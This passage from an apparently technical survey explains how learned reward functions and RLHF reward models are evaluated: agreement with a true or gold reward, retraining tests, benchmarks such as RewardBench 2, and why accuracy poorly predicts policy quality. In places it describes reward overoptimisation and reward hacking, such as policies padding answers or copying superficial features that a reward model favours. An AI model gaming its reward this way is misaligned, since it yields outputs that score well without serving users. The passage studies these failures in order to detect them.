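Wilde and Alonso-Mora proved that both problems can be arbitrarily bad. Unless the alignment is exactly 1, the lost reward has no upper limit. For example, suppose one path has a penalty of 1,000 on the first feature and none on the second, while another has none on the first and 1,030 on the second. The user weights the features equally, so the total penalties are 500 and 515. Learned weights of 0.51 and 0.49 have an alignment of 0.9998 with the user's, but they give totals of 510 and 504.7, so the robot takes the wrong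 path and loses 15. If both features were 1,000 times larger, it would lose 15,000. That is still only 3% of the total penalty, so an unlimited absolute loss isn't always serious. The second theorem concerns relative reward, the share of the best possible reward that the robot obtains. A high share in one planning problem doesn't guarantee a share above zero in another.

Simulations by Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest that the problem also occurs outside worst cases. They drew 100 random sets of weights, treated each as an estimate of the others, and repeated this with 40 random seeds. Across three robot tasks, the average Pearson correlation between alignment and relative reward was only 0.41 to 0.45. The correlation between relative reward in one problem and in another was 0.44 for navigation, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks. Random estimates are often far from the user's weights,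 so these figures may not apply to the small errors of a good learning method. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest testing an estimate on several problems, perhaps chosen to be as difficult for it as possible.

### Combining the tests

Azad and colleagues compared two policies for opening a door with a simulated hand, one trained on the true reward and one on the learned reward. The policies had similar returns, at 97 and 98. They then gave both policies the same observations from 50 recorded trajectories and plotted every component of their actions. The plots matched closely, which suggests that the policies reached similar returns by similar means. But the observations came from the recorded data, where two offline policies are most likely to agree. The comparison would be more informative if it included a copied policy and states outside the recordings.

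Besides the correlations described earlier, Chen and colleagues ran other tests that depended on the task. In the mazes and the kitchen, they trained a new policy on the learned reward and measured its success rate or the number of subtasks it completed. For two higher-dimensional tasks, pushing a T-shaped block into place and turning a pen with a robot hand, they used trajectory discrimination instead. They collected equal numbers of high-quality and low-quality trajectories, scored them with the learned reward, and measured how often the scores classified them correctly.

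Testing whether the learned reward can tell good trajectories from bad ones avoids the risk that policy training will fail on a difficult task, but this is a coarse form of the agreement test and has the same weaknesses. A reward can also pass without correctly ranking the good trajectories against each other.

### Ranking rewards without a true reward

In 2026, Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, proposed a test that needs neither a true reward nor retraining on each candidate. It starts from pairs of trajectories, one from an expert and one from a worse policy. The method first estimates Q_E(s, a), the value of taking action a and then following the expert. It also trains a policy to copy the worse trajectories, then improves that policy in small steps:

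π_new(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) exp(Â(s, a)/α).

Â(s, a) is Q_E(s, a) minus its average over the current policy's actions, and α sets the step size. For example, suppose two actions have values of 1 and 0 and the policy starts by choosing them equally often. With α = 1, the probability of the better action rises to 0.73 after one step and 0.88 after two. Wang and colleagues proved that each exact update improves the policy, so the policies in the sequence are ordered from worst to best.

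To test a candidate reward, they run each policy in the environment, calculate its average return under the candidate, and compute Spearman's correlation between those returns and the ranking. They average the result over starting states. They can reuse the same sequence of policies for any number of candidates. The table shows the scores for Half-Cheetah and for a grid task with a key and a door.

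| Candidate reward | Key and door | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant (door) or random (Half-Cheetah) | −0.94 | −0.93 |

The order is right, and shaping makes no difference. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, computed from the original pairs alone, was a perfect 1 for the first four rewards in both tasks.

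The last row is less reassuring than it looks. The same random reward with its sign reversed would have scored 0.93, well above the true reward with a small bonus, because reversing the sign reverses the ranking of the policies. The policies lie on a single path from poor to expert behaviour, so any reward that rises steadily along that path will score well. Mirage would probably score well too, because nothing steers those policies towards the mirage.

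Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score shows adequacy only where the trajectories provide coverage, and that poor estimates of Q_E can distort the ranking. The test is therefore more reliable for rejecting candidates than for approving them.

### What each test can expose

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient over retraining partly because retraining takes more resources, and partly because it tests only the trajectories a reward ranks highest. The second is a good reason to compare scores if the reward may later be used in a different environment. If the environment stays fixed, though, the highest-ranked trajectories are the ones a well-trained agent will produce.

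Comparing scores and training a new policy both miss faults on steps they don't cover, as Gleave and colleagues point out for any method that treats the reward as a black box. A mistake in the supposed true reward also affects both tests. Their other weaknesses differ, so a disagreement between them can help locate the fault. If the scores agree but the new policy does badly, the next step is to train a policy on the true reward with the same algorithm. If that policy also does badly, the algorithm is the likely problem. If it does well, the learned reward may be hard to optimise or wrong on steps outside the sample. Scoring the failed policy's actions with both rewards can show which.

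| Situation | Agreement test | Retraining test |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards differ only by shaping | May reject a good reward | Accepts it if training succeeds |
| Training algorithm fails | Unaffected | May reject a good reward |
| Wrong order among options the agent doesn't choose | Detects it if the sample includes them | Misses it until the environment changes |
| Bad action with a very high learned score | Misses it if the sample omits it | Detects it if training finds it |
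| Fault on steps that neither test visits | Misses it | Misses it |
| Supposed true reward is wrong | Misses it | Misses it |

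## Agreement tests for language-model rewards

Developers also use learned rewards to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to people's choices between responses, then train the language model, which is the policy, to write responses that score highly. The reward model usually gives one score to a whole response, so an agreement test can treat each response as a single action in reply to a prompt.

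When each episode has only one action, shaping just adds a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt. This constant can differ between prompts, so, like the differences between starting states described earlier, it can distort a correlation that pools prompts, but not a comparison of responses to the same prompt.

Nobody can write down the true reward for a helpful answer, so researchers usually replace it with labels that mark which of two responses is better, and report pairwise accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the task harder by pairing one correct response with three wrong ones for most of its 1,865 prompts, so the expected score for guessing falls from 50% to 25%. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists newer benchmarks that test reward models on long documents and on criteria that differ between users.

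### Gold rewards

A fixed set of labels can't score the new responses that a policy writes during training, so many experiments use a second reward model, called a gold reward, in place of the unknown true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did this in 2022 to study reward-model overoptimisation, in which training a policy on an imperfect learned reward eventually makes its responses worse. Later experiments adopted the practice.

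A gold reward model can easily score any response, but agreement with it only shows that two models are alike. Suppose quality and length are independent and vary equally, and both reward models score a response as its quality plus half its length. The two models have a correlation of 1 with each other but only 0.89 with quality. A policy that learned to pad its answers would score higher on both. Errors that the models don't share lower their agreement with each other. If each model has a correlation of 0.9 with what people want and their errors are independent, the correlation between them is only 0.81.

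Results in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) suggest that a reward model ranks higher when the gold reward comes from the same model family. The researchers trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on each of 13 reward models and measured the improvement with a gold reward. When the gold reward was ArmoRM, five reward models from the Skywork family ranked fifth to ninth. When the gold reward was itself a Skywork model, the same five ranked first to fifth. The gaps between individual models were small compared with the variation between runs, so the pattern is more convincing than any single comparison.

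### Recovering the reward behind a trained model

The agreement test avoids this problem when researchers want to know which reward shaped a language model. The reward model used in training is then the correct standard, even if it has faults. Researchers can train a language model on a known reward, try to recover that reward from the model's responses, and compare the recovered reward with the known one.

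Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, began with a toy task in which a small language model completed sentences of the form "The {entity} is {adjective}". The true reward was a fixed rule that rewarded non-toxic adjectives and penalised toxic ones. After training the model on this rule, they paired its non-toxic completions with toxic ones from before training. They fitted a reward to score the non-toxic completion in each pair further above the toxic one, with a double penalty whenever the toxic completion scored higher.

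On 250 toxic and 250 non-toxic sentences, the recovered reward had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90. It correctly classified 225 of the 250 sentences in one class but also put 77 sentences from the other class there, for an overall accuracy of about 80%. Kendall's correlation was only 0.40, mostly because of ties. If the true reward takes only two values, half of all pairs are tied under it, and even a recovered reward that separated the classes perfectly could reach only about 0.71 on tau-b. A correlation of 0.40 then means that the recovered reward correctly ordered about 78% of the pairs containing one toxic and one non-toxic sentence.

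They then trained models with 70 million and 410 million parameters to avoid toxic language, this time with a toxicity classifier as the true reward. The recovered rewards classified 84% and 89% of test sentences correctly, slightly better than the classifier itself, so they can't be exact copies of it. The fitting procedure used sentences already sorted into toxic and non-toxic, so the recovered rewards may have learned part of the distinction from the sorting.

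Retraining gave mixed evidence. For the smaller model, training on the original reward cut the probability of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.7%, and training on the recovered reward cut it to 6.2%. For the larger model, the original reward only reduced it from 23.7% to 22.2%, so the similar result with the recovered reward, 22.3%, is weak evidence of agreement. Joselowitz and colleagues also saved the recovered reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight versions classified about equally well but differed in how strongly they rewarded non-toxic sentences and penalised toxic ones, so classification accuracy can't show which is closest to the original.

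Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, worked with a larger language model, Llama-2-7B, and five existing reward models. They trained the language model on each reward model, then tried to recover the reward by comparing its responses with those of the original model. Their method assumes that

R(x, y) = β log[π_E(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + c(x),

where x is the prompt, y the response, π₀ the original model and π_E the trained one. The constant β sets how strongly training held the model near its starting point, and c(x) depends only on the prompt. So if training made one response ten times as likely and left another unchanged, the first must have a reward higher by 2.3β. Beigi and colleagues didn't compute these probabilities. They trained a network to pick out the one response from the trained model among four from the original, which leads to the same reward up to scale and a constant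 for each prompt.

Across the five rewards, they reported an average Spearman correlation of 0.865, an average Pearson correlation of 0.885 and an average pairwise accuracy of 85.8%. They claimed in the introduction that the correlation was at least 0.89 in every case, but the Spearman correlations in the detailed results range from 0.81 to 0.89.

They also measured top-10% agreement, the overlap between the highest-scoring tenth of responses under each reward, because an overall correlation can hide disagreement among the highest scores. Average agreement was 91.1%, compared with the 10% expected by chance. For two normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.885, it would be about 67%. Either the recovered rewards were unusually accurate at the top, or the best responses formed a distinct group that was easy to identify.

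Top-10% agreement can still fail to reveal a rare disaster. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, it would be about 99% even though the top-scoring action is the worst. Beigi and colleagues therefore also used the recovered rewards to train new policies, starting from the original model.

| Policy | Gold reward | Divergence from the trained model | Win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.15 | 0.046 | 18.2% |
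| Imitation of the trained model's responses | 3.78 | 0.044 | 38.5% |
| Trained on the recovered reward | 4.41 | 0.024 | 48.1% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 4.52 | 0.018 | 49.6% |
| Model trained on the gold reward | 4.55 | 0 | 50.0% |

The new policy trained on the recovered reward achieved 94% of the original gain in gold reward, and GPT-4, which judged the win rates, preferred the policy's responses almost as often as those of the model it was meant to reproduce. The divergence is less impressive than it looks, because the original model was itself only 0.046 away. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, did slightly better. Researchers can, however, inspect an explicit reward for features such as a preference for padding. The retraining test ranked the five recovered rewards in the same order as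 Spearman's correlation did, so here the correlation, which takes less computation, was a good guide to the retraining results.

### Predicting which reward trains a better policy

Developers who have to choose between reward models want to know whether accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested this by training ten versions of one reward model, each with a different share of its preference labels flipped. Each version served in turn as the gold reward for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured

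(gold reward after optimising the learned reward − starting gold reward) / (gold reward after optimising the gold reward − starting gold reward).

A value of 1 means that using the learned reward instead of the true reward caused no loss. The learned reward was optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned score, without changing the language model. With n = 16, its KL divergence from the original model is only about 1.8. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, changes the model and can move it much further from the original.

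The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. The most informative test pairs contained a middling response and a poor one for best-of-n, but a very good response and a middling one for PPO. This supports the reasoning behind top-10% agreement, because PPO pushes the policy further into the high scores. Collecting five responses per prompt instead of two also helped, but the PPO correlation with the best measure rose only from 0.64 to 0.69.

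Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy should imply if the learned reward is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. They solved their equations numerically, but the answer has a simple form. At accuracy a, each unit of learned reward gained by selecting high scorers brings on average

sin²(π(a − ½))

units of gold reward, where π is the number 3.14. That is 0.65 at 80% accuracy and 0.90 at 90%. With noise of this kind, as we have seen, stronger selection never lowers the gold reward. In the best-of-n experiments, it hardly fell with one gold reward but fell for nearly every learned reward with another. So accuracy alone couldn't predict overoptimisation, even though all ten models had the same architecture and differed mainly in random label errors. Reward models from different developers probably differ in more systematic ways.

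Malik and colleagues used a wide range of reward models, 113 in all, to choose the best of 16 responses to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. They judged the results by performance on standard tasks instead of a gold reward. Average performance had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score, so the benchmark is a good guide for this use.

The benchmark score was a much weaker guide for training. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, very low scores gave some indication of poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 trained about equally good policies. Some high-scoring reward models did much worse because they had been built from a different line of models than the policy, or trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model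 to their own base model. The results cover only the best checkpoint from each configuration, so we can't tell whether longer training would have produced differences between the reward models that looked equally good.

Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of their 13 reward models and found that accuracy predicted improvement even less well. For these comparisons, they used ArmoRM as the gold reward, both to label the test pairs and to measure improvement. Even on prompts from the policy's own training set, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a substantially worse predictor.

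| Reward model | Accuracy, training prompts | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 | Gain: Llama 3B | Gain: Llama 1B | Gain: OLMo 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 85.0% | 69–70% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 82.8% | 46.7% | 0.22 | −1.95 | 0.28 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 79.6% | 72.0% | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 77.8% | 38.7% | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

Training with InternLM2 produced the best OLMo policy of all 13 reward models but ruined the smaller Llama model. A GPT judge confirmed the damage, preferring the ruined model's responses to those of its starting version only 0.9% of the time. InternLM2's accuracy on the training prompts was 82.8% in both cases, because the calculation doesn't involve the policy. No single accuracy figure could have predicted both outcomes. Its low RewardBench 2 accuracy might have been a warning, but RM-Gemma-2B scored even lower and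 produced good policies. RM-Gemma-2B also worked well with Llama models despite its different lineage, so the lineage effect that Malik and colleagues found doesn't apply everywhere.

### Why some errors do no harm

To see why the policy matters so much, it helps to look at what training does to one response. PPO and related algorithms are policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of responses that score above the policy's current average. In the simplest mathematical model, the policy has a separate adjustable score for each response, and training changes the score of response y at the rate

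π(y) × (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the response's current probability, r(y) its reward and V the average reward under the policy. A higher score makes a response more likely relative to the others.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of analysis to show that an accurate reward can train a policy very slowly. Suppose a policy writes responses A and B equally often and C almost never, and A is truly the best and C the worst. One reward model gives them rewards of 1, 0.99 and −1. It ranks all three correctly but hardly distinguishes A from B, the two responses the policy usually writes, so the policy's score for A rises at a rate of only 0.0025. Another reward model gives them rewards of 1, −1 and 0. It ranks B and C in the wrong order, so its accuracy is 67%, but the policy's score for A rises at a rate of 0.5, 200 times as fast.

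Training speed depends partly on the variance of the reward over the policy's own responses to a prompt. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to this variance raised to the power −1/3, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. They also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slower than training with one whose accuracy is at most 2/N, where N is the number of possible responses. A reward that ranks the best response first and all the others in reverse order has an accuracy of 2/N. The same reward can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another, so a benchmark that ignores the policy can't measure this variance. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a learned reward with higher variance sometimes produced a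 better policy than training on the gold reward.

Shang and colleagues showed that some errors in a reward can help. In one of their examples, a policy starts with a 5% chance of writing the best response, a 50% chance of writing a mediocre one, and a 15% chance of writing each of three bad ones. The altered reward wrongly scores the mediocre response as low as the bad ones.

| Response | Probability | True reward | Rate of change | Altered reward | Rate of change |
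|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | 0.40 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Each bad one | 15% | −1 | −0.15 | −1 | −0.015 |

Under the true reward, the mediocre response's score rises eight times as fast as the best one's because the policy writes it more often. The best response therefore becomes less likely at first. Once the policy writes the mediocre response 99% of the time and the best one 1%, the best response's score rises at a rate of only 0.002, and training stalls. Under the altered reward, only the best response's score rises. The altered reward correctly orders four of the seven pairs that differ in true reward, an accuracy of 57%, but the policy reaches the best response sooner with it. Shang and colleagues proved that this advantage grows without limit as the initial probability of the best response decreases.

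The altered reward's advantage takes time to appear. Training on it slightly lowers the average true reward at first, because some of the probability taken from the mediocre response goes to bad ones. A developer with a small training budget might do better with the true reward, which quickly leads to a response with a true reward of 0.8.

The same equation shows which errors usually do no harm. Scoring a bad response somewhat too high or too low makes little difference if its score stays below the policy's average. An error on a very unlikely response also has little effect at first, because the equation multiplies that effect by the response's probability. However, the formal guarantee for unlikely responses is very weak over long training, so it does not rule out the rare errors that cause reward hacking. In the simple model above, with a reward error of 1 and one unit of training time,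 the responses with errors must have a combined probability below about one in a million to keep the final policy within 1% of what it would have been without them. That limit falls by a factor of about 22,000 with each further unit of time.

Errors are more dangerous on bad responses that the policy already writes often. If the learned reward scores such a response above the current average, training can stall there even when the best response still has the highest score. Partial credit can have the same effect. Shang and colleagues trained a model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier and each earned half a point, the model sometimes learned only the easy one. Rewarding only fully correct responses could teach both, but in the setting they reported, the model learned both in only about half of the runs and neither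 in the rest.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design a harm-aware accuracy, which ignores a ranking error if every rejected response scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations with improvement also stayed below 0.4. It also failed to identify InternLM2 as a bad reward model for Llama, giving it 85.0% for the Llama model it ruined and 85.4% for the OLMo model it improved most.

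### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Some reward models write out a judgement before choosing between two responses, so researchers can check the judgement as well as the choice. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies on three benchmarks differed by less than one percentage point. Lai and colleagues used each to train the same language model, and the learned reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

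The models' written judgements differed much more than their choices. In one example, a reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but cites the reply's bullet points as the reason. A policy trained on that preference might learn to use bullet points. On HelpSteer3, a benchmark with human preferences and critiques, RRM-32B's reasons were unsound for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues therefore defined a fidelity score, the share of pairs for which both the choice and the reasons are right. The score was 30.6% for RRM-32B and 44.5% for Qwen3-14B.

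Across the reward models tested, accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a Pearson correlation of only 0.366 with the average performance of the trained policies, while fidelity had a correlation of 0.947. The other two benchmarks gave similar contrasts. But the comparison covers only seven reward models, and RRM-32B accounts for much of the difference. Without it, the published averages give correlations of 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. Checking reasons seems to have been most useful for identifying a problem with one reward model that accuracy did not reveal at all. Fidelity is also itself a learned measure, because another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, wrote or compiled the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them.

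Training experiments further support the idea. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B only to make correct choices, its accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct choices with unsound reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding it only when the reasons were also right raised accuracy to 76.3% and cut that share to 29.2%. Policies averaged 59.4 on the final tests when trained with the first version and 61.7 when trained with the second, up from 53.9 before training. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar split from November 2026. When a reward model was no longer rewarded for applying the right criteria, its reward for correct choices kept growing, but its agreement with the reference criteria collapsed.

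### Scoring the policy's own responses

Where answers are objectively right or wrong, researchers can keep running the agreement test while the policy trains. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (November 2026) checked all 25,600 responses from each training run against an answer key. It had first calibrated two rewards on answers from four other language models, so that a score of 0.7 should mean a 70% chance of being correct, and then left them unchanged. This tests whether agreement holds as the policy's responses change.

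The better reward tracked the policy's true accuracy about twice as closely as the other reward did. Its average never exceeded that accuracy, and the gap between the average and the accuracy stayed flat throughout training. Longer responses didn't earn more reward. But the better reward led to a policy that was only partly better, because in some groups of responses neither reward gave the policy much usable signal.
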